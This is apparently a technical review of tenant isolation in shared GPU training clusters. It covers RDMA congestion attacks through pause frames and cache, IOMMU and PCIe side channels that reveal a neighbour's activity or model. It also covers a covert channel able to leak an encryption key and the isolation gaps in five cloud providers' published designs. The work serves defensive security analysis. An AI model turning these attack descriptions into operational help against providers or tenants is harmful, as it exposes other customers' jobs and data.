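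A bare-metal server can also slow other tenants by sending pause frames. At first they stop only traffic to that server, but if the attacker's other servers keep sending to it, the leaf's buffers fill and the pause can spread to the spine. If the provider turns it on, a watchdog available in many data-centre switches limits the damage by dropping the traffic of any port paused for too long.

Harmonic's rate limiter slows connections with forged congestion notifications, which contain only the addresses of the two machines and a queue pair number. This suggests that an attacker who knew these details could slow a victim's connection in the same way, unless a VRF or a similar barrier blocked the packets.

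InfiniBand prevents packet loss with credits instead of pause frames. The receiving end of each link reports its free buffer space to the sender, which transmits only when it has enough credit. If tenants send a server more traffic than its cable can carry, the leaf switch's buffers fill and it stops granting credits to the spine switches. Their buffers then fill too, and other tenants' packets can get stuck behind the attacker's. The hardware produces the credits, so a tenant can't forge them as easily as pause frames, but the congestion spreads in much the same way.

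InfiniBand can divide a link into virtual lanes with separate buffers and credits, which would keep a blocked lane from holding up the others. Ethernet can pause up to eight traffic classes separately. Neither provides enough lanes or classes to give every customer in a large cluster its own.

Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, ran training-like jobs side by side on several supercomputers, including Leonardo, which uses InfiniBand. They conclude that testing a job alone can be misleading, because placement and interference from other jobs can fundamentally change its performance at scale. Their benchmark reproduces the communication of real training but replaces the computation with timed waits. The conclusion covers different kinds of network, so it doesn't show how much of the interference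 comes from InfiniBand's credit-based flow control.

### Adaptive routing, packet spraying and rails

Conventional RoCE routing assigns each connection to one path, so two tenants' connections may share a crowded link while other links are idle. Adaptive routing lets switches choose less busy links as conditions change, and packet spraying spreads one connection's packets over many paths.

Both reduce accidental collisions between switches, but they can't add capacity to the last cable before an overloaded server. In a network that never drops packets, they may spread the backlog over more spine switches. Stopping the spread requires slowing the senders or discarding packets.

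NVIDIA combines adaptive routing with congestion control in its Spectrum-X Ethernet networks. The sender's card measures packets' round-trip time and sends more slowly when it rises. This is meant to reduce traffic to a slow server before pause frames spread and affect other connections. However, NVIDIA designed the method for the short, synchronised bursts of AI training and gave less priority to extreme cases where many senders overwhelm one receiver, which a hostile tenant could cause deliberately.

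OpenAI's Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) goes further by removing the need for pause frames. It sprays packets and resends lost ones quickly, and switches with full buffers can trim packets instead of pausing the link. With MRC, the victim lost no bandwidth in the seven-to-one test. Packet spraying probably explains only part of this, since MRC also removes the pause frames that held up the victim.

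In a separate test with 0.1% of packets dropped at random, MRC kept nearly full speed for large messages. At 1%, it reached only about a third of the intended throughput, and ordinary RoCE was practically unusable. An attacker who could keep causing losses on a victim's paths would therefore still slow the victim down. MRC also lets the sender choose each packet's path. That works well for OpenAI's own training clusters, but a hostile customer who controlled the card might be able to direct all its traffic at one link.

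The layout of the network can keep most of a tenant's traffic off shared links. In a rail-based layout, the first network card of every server in a group connects to one leaf switch, the second card to another leaf, and so on. Each leaf and its cards form a rail. Training software can keep most exchanges within a rail, so those packets cross only one switch. If all of a customer's servers are in one group, little of the job's traffic crosses the links to the spine, where another tenant's congestion could delay it.

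Rails also limit how far congestion spreads, because a blocked leaf switch directly affects only one rail. But a synchronised job has to wait for its slowest rail, so an attacker might need to congest only one. Tenants in the same group also share leaf switches, so they may share the switches' buffers.

This protection depends on where the provider places each job. As customers come and go, free servers become scattered, and a new job may have to span several groups or racks. In *MonkeyTree*'s simulation of 1,024 GPUs in 16 racks, up to 93% of the rack switches had more traffic than their uplinks could carry, even though the scheduler tried to keep each job together. Changing routes cannot fix that shortage. *MonkeyTree* proposes moving running jobs so that fewer of them span multiple racks, while NVIDIA's designs avoid the shortage by providing enough links for every server to send at full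 speed.

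## Learning a neighbour's activity through shared hardware

When two tenants compete for the same hardware, each can measure the delays that the other causes. A tenant who times their own transfers may therefore learn when a neighbour is active, and sometimes which memory the neighbour used. This leak is called a side channel. It can occur even when partitions and memory keys work correctly, because the attacker never receives the victim's packets. In a covert channel, two cooperating programs use the same effect to communicate, for example to get data out of a machine that is not allowed to send it openly.

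### How the card's cache leaks

A transfer takes longer when the card's cache lacks the address translation it needs. An attacker who shares the cache can exploit this difference in two ways:

- The attacker fills part of the cache with their own entries, waits, and repeats their own transfers. A slow transfer means that someone else's activity has displaced an entry.
- If the attacker may read the same memory as the victim, they can displace the translation for one page and later read that page. In this case a fast read is the telling one, because someone must have used the page and brought its translation back.

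*Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019) demonstrated the second method. The attacker and the victim were on separate machines, and both could read the memory of a third, a server, by RDMA. With a 100-gigabit ConnectX-4 card, the attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the victim had just read a chosen page, where guessing would give 50%. Each attempt took 57 microseconds. Accuracy was similar on a ConnectX-5. The attack also worked in CloudLab, a shared research cloud, while other users occupied 129 of the cluster's 199 machines, though its accuracy varied more there.

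The attack reveals that someone read a page, normally 4 kilobytes, but not which client read it or what the page contained. It was also less accurate against a real application, the key-value store Apache Crail. In a controlled test, an attacker using only the ordinary client software detected reads of a chosen item with 79% accuracy. An attacker who could also run a program on the server reached 96%, but each attempt took 19 milliseconds, so the attacker missed reads that came in quick succession.

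The card's manufacturer, Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), suggested giving each client its own protection domain. Tsai and colleagues found that this stopped the attack, but using 256 domains cut throughput by 15% and raised latency by 21%. All the RDMA applications they knew of used a single domain.

This defence matters for shared cards because tenants with separate virtual functions (VFs) already have separate protection domains. *Pythia* therefore doesn't show that a tenant can spy from one VF on another, though it doesn't rule this out either. *Noisy Neighbor* reports that on the newer BlueField-3, containers with their own VFs still share the card's caches. It used those caches to slow a victim but did not test what an attacker could learn from the delays.

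### Detecting the attack or dividing the cache

Liao, Wu and colleagues built a detector for this kind of attack (*Efficient RNIC Cache Side-channel Attack Detection through DPU-driven Architecture*, 2024). They assumed the cache layout that Tsai and colleagues had worked out for the ConnectX-4, and did not develop a new attack. The detector looks for a queue pair that touches every entry in one section of the cache, pauses, and then reads again.

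Liao and colleagues compared their detector, designed to run on a DPU, with an emulation of the switch-based defence by Xing and colleagues, which sends records of RDMA requests to a separate server for analysis. The emulated defence took 1.68 milliseconds to identify one attacker, and 19.79 milliseconds when there were 16 pairs of attackers and victims. In that time, an attacker could have completed many 57-microsecond attempts. Liao and colleagues' detector took 0.27 milliseconds. They conclude that it would leak nothing because it analyses each request before the next one arrives.

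However, this conclusion comes from recorded and synthetic requests in a hardware simulation, not from a live attack. An attacker could also probe more slowly, and Tsai and colleagues warn that attackers may stay below the threshold of any detector that relies on suspicious patterns.

A more reliable defence is to give each tenant a separate part of the cache. *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for cards that run tenants' own packet-processing programs, and points out that SR-IOV does not prevent side channels. In simulations, the design reduced throughput by less than 1.7% but made the chip up to 8.89% larger. Providers would need new hardware to use it.

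### Leaks elsewhere in the server

Dividing the card's cache would not close every side channel, because a transfer also passes through other shared parts of the server. Two studies used RDMA to observe those parts from another machine.

In *DEVIOUS*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) exploited the IOMMU's shared translation cache. Using BlueField-2 cards, they repeated the attack on Crail with an attacker who had access only to a separate memory region. The attacker identified the victim's read with 89% accuracy from one observation and 99% from 20. To reach 99%, the attacker must be able to make the victim repeat the request, which the researchers concede may be unrealistic.

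They also attacked one virtual machine from another on the same server, although each had its own devices. The IOMMU kept the tenants out of each other's memory, but its cache leaked their activity. This time the attacker probed the IOMMU with a GPU instead of a network card. By detecting when packets reached the victim's network card, the attacker could estimate the times of a remote user's keystrokes to within about 3 milliseconds on average.

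*Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a training job. A network card and a GPU often share a PCIe switch, so heavy traffic to the GPU delays the card's access to memory. The attacker, on another machine, repeatedly read four bytes from the server by RDMA. Each read took about 1.3 microseconds when the PCIe link was quiet and 9.6 microseconds when the processor and GPU were exchanging a large array.

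The victim trained one of ten models on the GPU, from simple logistic regression to image-recognition networks such as ResNet-18. The attacker's classifier identified the model correctly every time from the pattern of delays. The victim had the GPU to itself, so giving each tenant a separate GPU would not have prevented the leak.

The classifier chose among ten models that it had already observed on the same server, which is much easier than identifying an unknown model. All ten trained on small images of handwritten digits. Tan and colleagues also tried to recover a model's individual layers and failed. They looked for a public cloud in which to repeat the attack but found none that rented out two virtual machines connected by RDMA.

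### What partitions and whole-node rental remove

These attacks depend on what the attacker can reach:

| Demonstration | Shared hardware that leaks | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | Translation cache in a server's network card | RDMA access to memory that the victim also uses | Whether someone read a chosen page |
| *DEVIOUS*, remote | IOMMU cache in a server | RDMA access to any memory on that server | Which stored item a client requested |
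| *DEVIOUS*, local | IOMMU cache in a server | A virtual machine with a GPU on the victim's server | When packets arrive |
| *Invisible Probe* | PCIe switch between network card and GPU | RDMA access to any memory on the victim's server | Which of ten known models is training |

A partition or a separate routing table blocks remote attacks on servers that belong entirely to another tenant, because the attacker cannot connect to them.

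Partitioning the network is not enough when tenants share a server. The attacker could register a buffer in their own container on that server and read it from another machine they rent. The partition would let these packets through because both ends belong to the same tenant, but the reads would use the same PCIe switch and IOMMU as the victim's traffic. Kim, Park and colleagues note that their remote attacks could work between virtual machines in this way.

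Whole-node rental and bare metal both remove this route because no other tenant has a program or a network card on the victim's server. If the provider also uses partitions, none of the demonstrated attacks can reach the servers that run a training job.

Customers who read from the same storage server by RDMA remain exposed, however they rent their GPU servers, because they are in much the same position as the clients in *Pythia*. An attacker might learn when another customer reads a particular part of the stored data. The risk is smaller if the storage service uses a separate protection domain for each customer, and smaller still if customers cannot reach its memory by RDMA.

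Shared servers can also carry covert channels. *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020) describes two cooperating parties who each have private memory on a third machine. One sends RDMA requests that create a queue at a particular memory bank on that machine, and the other measures the delay. The channel carried 74 kilobits per second in CloudLab. A gigabyte would take about 30 hours at that speed, so the channel is poorly suited to stealing a large model's weights, but it could send a 256-bit encryption key in a few milliseconds. It requires a malicious program on the victim's side and a machine that both parties can reach.

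### What a training job could reveal

An attacker who shares only switches with the victim can still measure congestion. None of the studies above tested whether these measurements are enough to learn about a training job, so the discussion below is inferred from how such jobs communicate.

Timing is the information most likely to leak. A training job exchanges gradients at every update, which creates regular bursts of traffic. An attacker who detected these bursts could estimate how long each update takes, when the job starts and stops, and when it pauses because of a failure. Other tenants' traffic would add noise, and packet spraying would weaken the signal on any one link.

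Message sizes would be harder to obtain. The volume of gradients depends on the number of parameters, so an attacker who could measure it might estimate the model's size. But a delay shows how busy a link was, not how many bytes one tenant sent, and the job may split its gradients among many links and send them in several pieces.

Memory access patterns would probably reveal less about training than about a key-value store. In a store, the page a client reads can show which record it wanted. A training program tends to reuse the same communication buffers at every step, whatever the data. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception, because they send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model, and the amount of traffic between GPUs therefore depends partly on the data.

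A training job's contents are better protected than its activity, and none of these experiments recovered weights, gradients or training examples. Even the attacker in *Invisible Probe*, who could reach the victim's server, learned which model was running but not its layers. These results cover only particular cards and attacks, the newest on a BlueField-2, so future attacks might recover more.

### What encryption hides

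Ordinary InfiniBand and RoCE traffic is unencrypted, and *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a programmable RDMA card, notes that the routable version of RoCE does not directly support encryption. An attacker who can read the packets therefore does not need a side channel, which is why Tsai and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot see the victim's traffic.

In the 2022 talk *Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications*, Taranov concludes that RDMA needs a secure transport. The security features of NVMe-oF, a protocol for reaching storage drives over a network, do not make up for an insecure RDMA connection underneath.

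Some current cards, such as the BlueField-3, include cryptography accelerators. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the BlueField-3 could encrypt storage traffic without involving the server's processor, but their experiments compare RDMA with TCP and do not measure the overhead of encryption. RoCE packets are IP packets, so IPsec can in principle protect them. It can't be applied directly to native InfiniBand packets, which have a different format.

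A provider may not encrypt RDMA traffic even if the card has a cryptography accelerator. A customer would need to ask whether encryption covers the back-end network, where it starts and ends, and who holds the keys. Server-to-server encryption also prevents switches from adding up gradients for the servers during training, because the switches can't read the encrypted values.

Encryption is a second barrier between tenants if a partition or route is wrong, provided the same mistake doesn't also give the unintended recipient the key.

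Encryption would not stop the side channels described above, because the attacker measures delays in their own transfers and doesn't need to read the victim's packets. After decrypting a packet, the card still has to translate its address, and the data still crosses PCIe and passes through the IOMMU. Encryption hardware can also create a new leak if tenants share it. Zhou and colleagues warn that on Netronome's Agilio, a programmable card, a program can tell from delays at the shared accelerators whether other programs are encrypting data.

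Someone watching the network can also see when encrypted packets travel, how large they are and which machines exchange them. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to identify the websites people visited. Encryption would likewise leave a training job's regular bursts visible. To hide them, the cards would have to send at a constant rate and fill the pauses with dummy packets, which would take up bandwidth that other tenants could use.

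## What the large clouds disclose about their rented clusters

A customer's exposure to these attacks depends on what the provider rents out and how it separates tenants. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Oracle and Alibaba have all published some of these details in manuals, blog posts and engineering papers. The companies are describing their own systems, and customers can check only a few of the claims. Outside reviews are rare, but AWS (2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group examined the architecture of its Nitro servers in 2023 and affirmed all of its security claims.

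### Azure: a partition for each scale set

Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud rent virtual machines (VMs) that have both an ordinary Ethernet connection and an InfiniBand connection. Microsoft says RDMA works only over the InfiniBand connection.

*MVAPICH2 at Azure* (Jose, 2023), a slide deck by a Microsoft engineer, lists the main features of these machines. Each server runs one VM, the VM uses virtual functions that bypass the host completely, and P_Keys isolate tenants from each other.

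The GPUs have changed since 2023, but the rule of one VM per server appears to hold. Microsoft puts 18 VMs and 72 GPUs in each rack of NVIDIA's GB300 system and rents it only as VMs with four GPUs. Oracle's *How OCI bet big on modern AI cloud* describes the closely related GB200 rack as 72 GPUs in 18 servers. If the GB300 rack has the same layout, each VM fills a server. Microsoft says that each GPU in an older machine with eight AMD GPUs has its own InfiniBand connection. Azure's training customers therefore probably don't share network cards, which would rule out attacks that exhaust or observe a shared card.

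The tenant boundary on Azure is the scale set, a group of VMs that a customer creates and manages together. Microsoft states that VMs in different scale sets are isolated, and that VMs must be in the same scale set, or the same availability set (another way of grouping VMs), to communicate by RDMA. The boundary does not depend on the customer's virtual network, which these VMs don't require.

Microsoft's *Set up Message Passing Interface for HPC* defines a "tenant" as one scale set or availability set, which is smaller than a customer, and explains that each new tenant gets different P_Keys. A customer with two scale sets therefore has two partitions, and an attacker who breaks into a job on one scale set should not gain RDMA access to the other. The P_Keys stay the same as long as the scale set exists, even when the customer adds or removes machines.

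Some communication libraries need the P_Key, so Microsoft explains how to read it from inside the VM. Linux presents each entry in the card's P_Key table as a file. Microsoft tells customers to read the first two and use the larger value. In its example the larger value is 0x800b, which means full membership of partition 0x000b.

Azure presumably makes tenants limited members of the default partition, as NVIDIA recommends. If they were full members, one of the two P_Keys would be 0xffff, which is larger than any tenant's key, and Microsoft's rule would pick the wrong one. Microsoft doesn't say directly whether tenants are limited members, but a customer can check by looking for 0xffff in the two files.

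The files show only what the card's table contains, not whether the switches also check P_Keys. The VM bypasses the host, so Azure could enforce a partition on each packet only at the card or the switches.

Microsoft's published limits don't explain how the largest jobs run. A scale set that uses InfiniBand can have 100 VMs by default and 300 on request, which is at most 2,400 GPUs at eight per VM. Yet *Performance at Scale* (Affaticati, Rastegari et al., 2025) reports a benchmark on 1,344 Azure VMs with 10,752 H100 GPUs. Microsoft must have either raised the limit or connected several scale sets. If it connected scale sets, the isolation boundary would differ from the one in its manual.

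Microsoft does not mention InfiniBand encryption in these guides. It also does not describe its management keys, the firewall for management packets on tenants' cards, or what it does to a card between customers. Customers therefore can't tell from the guides how well Azure protects the partitions against a tenant who attacks the subnet manager.

### AWS: a network of its own, with encryption

AWS's training clusters use the company's own device, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), instead of InfiniBand or RoCE. According to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*, EFA uses a protocol called Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD), and programs reach the device directly, bypassing the operating system's kernel. Most recent machine types support RDMA reads and writes, and many of the GPU types support GPUDirect RDMA.

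#### What separates tenants

EFA traffic can't leave the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), which is a private network inside AWS, or the availability zone, which is a group of data centres in one region. It also isn't routable, so if a customer connects its VPC to someone else's, ordinary IP traffic can cross the connection but EFA traffic can't. A mistake in that connection therefore would not expose the training network.

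Inside a VPC, customers control traffic with security groups, which are sets of firewall rules attached to a machine's network interfaces. AWS's *Get started with EFA and NCCL for ML workloads on Amazon EC2* requires a group that allows all traffic to and from its own members, so every machine in a job can reach every other. Customers could presumably separate two jobs in one VPC by putting them in different groups.

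The guide's sample group also accepts remote logins from any internet address. AWS warns that this is for testing only. A customer who kept the setting would expose the machines' ordinary network connection, however well EFA was protected.

EFA does not need IP addresses. AWS (2024) introduced an "EFA-only" interface that has none, because SRD works with MAC addresses. A tenant with root might try to forge a MAC address, so something outside the tenant's control has to check it. AWS doesn't identify that component in its EFA guides, but it is probably the Nitro hardware, AWS's own cards for networking and storage. According to AWS, a small hypervisor assigns virtual functions of these cards to customers' VMs, so AWS keeps control of the cards.

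#### Who shares a server

Unlike Azure, AWS rents out parts of GPU servers with RDMA. Its list of machines that support EFA includes p5.4xlarge, a small version of the p5.48xlarge. It also includes small sizes of the G6, G7 and Trn2 families. (Trn2 machines use AWS's own Trainium chips instead of GPUs.) The smallest listed P5 supports RDMA but not direct transfers to GPU memory. The smallest listed G7 and Trn2 machines support both.

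Several customers may therefore use RDMA on one server. AWS doesn't disclose whether these customers' EFA devices run on the same physical card or, if so, how it divides the card's caches and processing units. This matters because separate virtual functions did not prevent the published attacks on shared cards. Those attacks were on hardware from NVIDIA and other vendors, so they don't show that EFA is vulnerable. A customer who rents the largest size of an instance family would usually avoid sharing a card, because that size normally takes up the whole server.

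In 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine to provide a separate assurance for the VMs themselves, which AWS describes as "formally verified assurance of VM isolation", meaning a mathematical proof. A proof that one VM can't read another's memory would not by itself show that the two can't slow each other's network traffic.

#### What Nitro encrypts

Of the five, only AWS promises in its documents to encrypt traffic on the training network. *Data protection in Amazon EC2* says that Nitro hardware automatically encrypts traffic between certain types of machine, with 256-bit keys and no effect on network performance. The method also authenticates the data, so the receiving card can detect altered or forged packets.

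The encryption applies if three conditions hold:

- Both machines are of a type on AWS's list.
- They are in the same region.
- They are in the same VPC or in two connected VPCs, and the traffic doesn't pass through a virtual device such as a load balancer.

EFA traffic meets the last two conditions automatically because it can't leave its VPC or zone, so the only remaining condition is the machine type. As of May 2026, the encryption list included the main GPU training machines from P4d to P6e-GB200, and the Trainium machines from Trn1 to Trn2u. It did not include the newer P7 or Trn3, which have since appeared on the list of machines that support EFA. AWS may have updated the encryption list too. Customers can check with a command that returns every machine type with encryption.

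AWS's *Data protection* guide for high-performance computing applies this directly to RDMA. It notes that EFA bypasses the operating system and concludes that EFA traffic between cluster members "is automatically encrypted". That conclusion is based on the statement that "some instance types" encrypt traffic, so it covers only those types. The guide says the same protection applies to traffic between a cluster and Amazon's FSx for Lustre storage service.

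This answers two of the questions a customer should ask about encryption. The encryption covers the back-end network, and it starts and ends in the Nitro hardware. The guides don't explain who holds the keys. Since the process is automatic and the customer supplies nothing, AWS presumably manages the keys. The encryption would then protect against someone who taps a cable or compromises a switch, but not against AWS or an attacker who controls its Nitro hardware.

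Customers can also require encryption. AWS's *Enforce VPC encryption in transit* describes a monitoring mode, which records in the network's logs whether each flow was encrypted, and an enforcing mode, which refuses machines and services that allow unencrypted traffic. AWS does not mention EFA there, so customers can't assume that the logs will include RDMA transfers, but the enforcing mode should still keep out machines without Nitro encryption.

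### Google Cloud: a closed network that is open inside

Google rents GPU machines with RoCE. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* describes the RoCE VPC network, a type of VPC that accepts only RDMA network interfaces. It has one version for VMs (A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X) and another for bare metal (A4X Max). A machine's other interfaces must join an ordinary VPC. Google also offers RDMA over its own Falcon protocol on its H4D machine type.

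#### The outer boundary

All machines on a RoCE network in Google Cloud must be in the same zone. Google doesn't allow the network to use external IP addresses, VPN tunnels, custom routes, packet forwarding or connections to other VPCs. A customer therefore can't open it to the internet or join it to another customer's network by mistake.

Google doesn't explain in its networking guides how it enforces this boundary. For VMs, Google Cloud says the firewall logs record allowed traffic "once per tunnel establishment". This suggests that Google wraps the packets in a tunnel between machines, much as VXLAN does, but it doesn't describe the tunnel or where it ends.

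The question matters more for bare metal, where the customer has root on the server and could bypass any check that runs on its processor. Google gives each of these networks a single range of IPv6 addresses that the customer can't change. It assigns the range to the network profile, and each profile belongs to a zone. Google's description of the ranges suggests that two customers in the same zone may use the same one, in which case Google would have to distinguish them by something else, such as the switch port.

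Google also reserves some UDP ports and a small block of addresses on the bare-metal RoCE network for its own use, but doesn't explain why. Some of its systems may communicate with the customer's server over the training network. If so, Google has to protect them from the customer.

#### Rules inside the network

An ordinary Google VPC blocks incoming traffic unless a rule allows it, but a RoCE network allows all traffic in both directions by default. This default applies within one customer's network, so it connects all the jobs the customer runs there but doesn't connect different customers. A compromised job could send RDMA packets to any other job in the network, with only memory keys to protect the data.

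Customers can add firewall rules for VMs, but these are much simpler than usual. A rule can apply only to incoming traffic and must cover all protocols and ports. It can't allow RDMA reads while blocking writes. It can match either all senders or those with a given secure tag, a label that the customer attaches to machines.

Suppose a company runs two jobs in one RoCE network and tags their machines "red" and "blue". To separate them, it needs three rules:

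1. Deny traffic from everyone to all machines.
2. With higher priority, allow traffic from "red" to "red".
3. With higher priority, allow traffic from "blue" to "blue".

If the company forgets the first rule, the other two have no effect, because the default still allows red to reach blue. A rule based on a tag can only allow traffic, so the company can't use one to deny red access to blue.

The firewall is also stateless, so it checks each packet separately and doesn't automatically allow replies. In the example, each allow rule covers both directions because the sender and receiver have the same tag. If the red machines also used a storage server with its own tag, the company would need one rule for traffic to the server and another for traffic back.

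According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage firewall rules for RoCE VPC networks*, the customer creates a firewall policy of a special type, adds rules to it, and then associates it with the network. Until that last step, the network remains open to all internal traffic.

Google's bare-metal networks have no firewall, and customers can't add rules to them, so a customer who wants to separate two jobs has to place them in different RoCE networks.

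Customers also have few ways to test the boundary. Google doesn't support its connectivity tests or packet mirroring on RDMA networks. Its firewall doesn't log traffic that the default rules allow, so a network with only those rules produces no firewall logs. If a customer adds a deny rule, the log contains only a sample of the blocked packets.

The guides don't mention encryption of RoCE traffic. They also don't state whether a VM takes up a whole server, so it is unclear whether two customers can share an RDMA card.

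### Oracle: two partitions in one rack

Oracle rents whole bare-metal servers, so its customers don't share network cards. It has published more about its isolation than the other large clouds, including how it admits servers to RoCE networks and how it protects InfiniBand's partitions and subnet manager.

The provider's newer GB200 racks connect all 72 GPUs through NVLink switches, so if two customers shared a rack, their traffic would have to be separated on NVLink as well as InfiniBand.

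Oracle therefore sets both boundaries at once. When a customer launches what Oracle calls a GPU memory cluster, the company's software:

1. starts the customer's servers in a rack;
2. creates an NVLink partition, which authorises those servers' GPUs to communicate with each other;
3. adds the servers to the customer's InfiniBand partition, which connects them to servers in other racks.

A rack can contain several such clusters on different servers, for example one on ten servers and another on eight, with separate NVLink partitions. Some of Oracle's racks use RoCE instead of InfiniBand.

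Oracle continuously checks whether the NVLink and back-end networks are configured as the customer requested, and corrects any differences automatically. These checks could catch a server left in the wrong NVLink partition, although Oracle doesn't report how long a correction takes.

Oracle says the arrangement allows "multiple isolated AI workloads" in one rack but doesn't specify whether those workloads can belong to different customers. If they can, the customers share NVLink switches as well as InfiniBand or Ethernet ones, and their isolation depends on both the NVLink and network partitions being configured correctly. If each rack has only one customer, an error in an NVLink partition would expose one of that customer's jobs to another of its own jobs.

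Customers can also ask for particular firmware versions on a rack's servers, GPUs and NVLink switches, and Oracle installs them. This helps keep long jobs stable, but it could leave a known flaw in place if Oracle accepted an outdated version. Oracle doesn't say what it would refuse.

### Alibaba: shared cards by design

Alibaba is the clearest example of several tenants sharing one RDMA card. It runs customers' programs in secure containers. Its engineers have described how set-up commands pass through the host under Stellar, and how the company's AI clusters use a tenant number in each IPv6 address to separate traffic.

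Most of these disclosures come from research papers and engineering articles, which explain the mechanisms in more detail than Azure's or Google's manuals do but don't guarantee customers any particular level of isolation. They also cover performance more than attacks. For example, Alibaba hasn't explained how it stops a container from forging the tenant number in its source address.

*Bifrost* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper, presents Alibaba's next general-purpose VPC network, which carries applications such as databases and web servers. Its evaluation uses Redis and Nginx. The paper shouldn't be taken as evidence about the GPU clusters, because they use RDMA and it concerns the kind of traffic that customers now send over TCP.

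### The five providers compared

"Inferred" marks an answer that follows from other published details but that the provider hasn't stated.

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud | Oracle | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the customer rent? | VMs | Mostly VMs | VMs or bare metal | Bare metal | Secure containers |
| Which network carries RDMA? | InfiniBand | EFA | Mainly RoCE | RoCE or InfiniBand | Ethernet |
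| Who shares an RDMA card? | Nobody, on current GPU machines (inferred) | Not disclosed; some VMs use only part of a server | Nobody on bare metal; not disclosed for VMs | Nobody | Several containers |
| What marks the tenant boundary? | Scale set or availability set, with its own P_Key | VPC and zone, then security group | RoCE VPC network | Compute cluster, plus an NVLink partition in newer racks | Tenant number in the IPv6 address |
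| Who enforces it? | The card, and perhaps the switches (inferred) | Nitro hardware (inferred) | Not disclosed | Switches, and on InfiniBand also the card | Alibaba's software on the server, and the card |
| Is RDMA traffic encrypted? | No encryption described | Yes, on listed machine types | No encryption described | No encryption described | No encryption described |
| What is the main gap? | Protection of the subnet manager | Whether customers share a card | Enforcement on bare metal | Whether customers share a rack | Protection against forged addresses |

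Gaps in a provider's documents limit what a customer can verify before signing a contract, but they don't mean a protection is missing. Google, for instance, must enforce its VPC boundary somewhere, and companies often withhold such details on purpose. For a training job on whole servers, the most important unknown is usually whether another tenant with root access can change the boundary. Only Oracle has described its defences against this in detail.

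The table also shows why customers can't assume that one provider's assurance applies to another. On Azure, two jobs from the same customer are separate if they run in different scale sets. In a Google RoCE network, they can reach each other until the customer adds rules or creates a second network.

### Training sites built for a few users

The largest training clusters differ from any that a customer can order using these manuals. Microsoft and Oracle run sites where OpenAI trains its models. These sites have so few users that a job's neighbour is less likely to be an unknown paying customer. It may be another OpenAI job, one of the operator's systems, or the operator's own AI research team.

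Not all of these sites use the same network. In October 2025, Microsoft announced a cluster of more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs for OpenAI's workloads. NVIDIA gives the exact number as 4,608, all connected by InfiniBand, and mentions the network's "performance isolation capabilities" without explaining them. At four GPUs per VM, the cluster has 1,152 VMs, again far more than the limit of 300 per scale set in Microsoft's manual. Microsoft later reported that it had deployed tens of thousands of GB300 GPUs for customers, so OpenAI isn't the only customer using them.

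Microsoft's Fairwater sites use Ethernet. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the design as it was when the second site opened near Atlanta, joining one in Wisconsin. Each site has a single cluster of NVIDIA GPUs on a back-end network with two tiers of switches, which run SONiC, Microsoft's own operating system. The design can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in what Microsoft calls "a single flat network".

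"Flat" means that the network has few tiers. An operator can still use routing tables or filters to prevent some servers from reaching others, but Microsoft's article doesn't mention any such division. It does describe "segmenting traffic", which here means sending different kinds of traffic over different networks according to their performance needs.

#### Who the neighbours are

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* states that the Fairwater sites support OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI Superintelligence Team, its Copilot products and "other leading AI workloads". In the same article, a Microsoft manager says that Fairwater runs one complex job across a huge amount of hardware, whereas traditional data centres run many applications for many customers.

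These two descriptions are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because one job can't fill the sites while OpenAI, Microsoft's researchers and Copilot all use them, unless they take turns. The first article supports a mixture of jobs. It describes training as now consisting of several kinds of work, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, to which Microsoft assigns capacity dynamically.

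Fairwater has few users but is not strictly a single-customer site. Two of its users, OpenAI and Microsoft's Superintelligence Team, develop competing models. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether their jobs run in the same building at the same time, or what would separate them if they did. The more basic problem for OpenAI is that Microsoft operates the switches and would configure any partition, so a partition can't protect OpenAI from Microsoft.

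Copilot's users send requests to an application and don't get root on a server or direct access to RDMA. To attack a training job over the back-end network, they would first have to break out of the application and take control of the server behind it.

The evidence for Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, is weaker. OpenAI calls it "our site with Oracle Cloud Infrastructure", which suggests that OpenAI is the main or only user, but OpenAI doesn't say that Oracle has no other customers there.

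#### A network designed for cooperative jobs

OpenAI uses its Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) protocol in Abilene and at Fairwater. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* describes the protocol's use in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, which run several jobs at once. Single jobs have used up to 75,000 GPUs. The paper is about surviving failures, and its main text doesn't discuss hostile tenants or encryption. Several of the design choices it describes would still affect isolation if unrelated tenants shared such a network.

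Routing is the most important of these. The sender's network card writes the packet's whole path into the destination address as a list of switches. Each switch removes its own number from the list, looks up the next one in a table and forwards the packet. The operators fill in this table when they install the switch and generally don't change it afterwards.

Many Ethernet designs for separating tenants instead update the switches whenever a server is reassigned to another tenant. If the tables at OpenAI's sites do stay fixed, tenant separation must come from something else. The operators could add filters at the ports next to the servers, enforce rules in the network cards, or give the whole cluster to users who trust each other. The paper describes none of these as a tenant boundary, though the last would fit a cluster with one customer.

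A hostile customer with root would have unusual control over such a network. The switch numbers follow the physical layout, and each card builds its paths from a configuration file on the server. A customer who could edit that file or create packets by hand might work out a path to any other server. The receiving card would still check the queue pair and the memory key.

Each MRC data packet also contains the memory address and key, so that the receiving card can store packets in whatever order they arrive. In ordinary RoCE, only the first packet of a long write contains the address and key. An eavesdropper who captured any one MRC data packet would have both, unless something outside the protocol encrypted the traffic.

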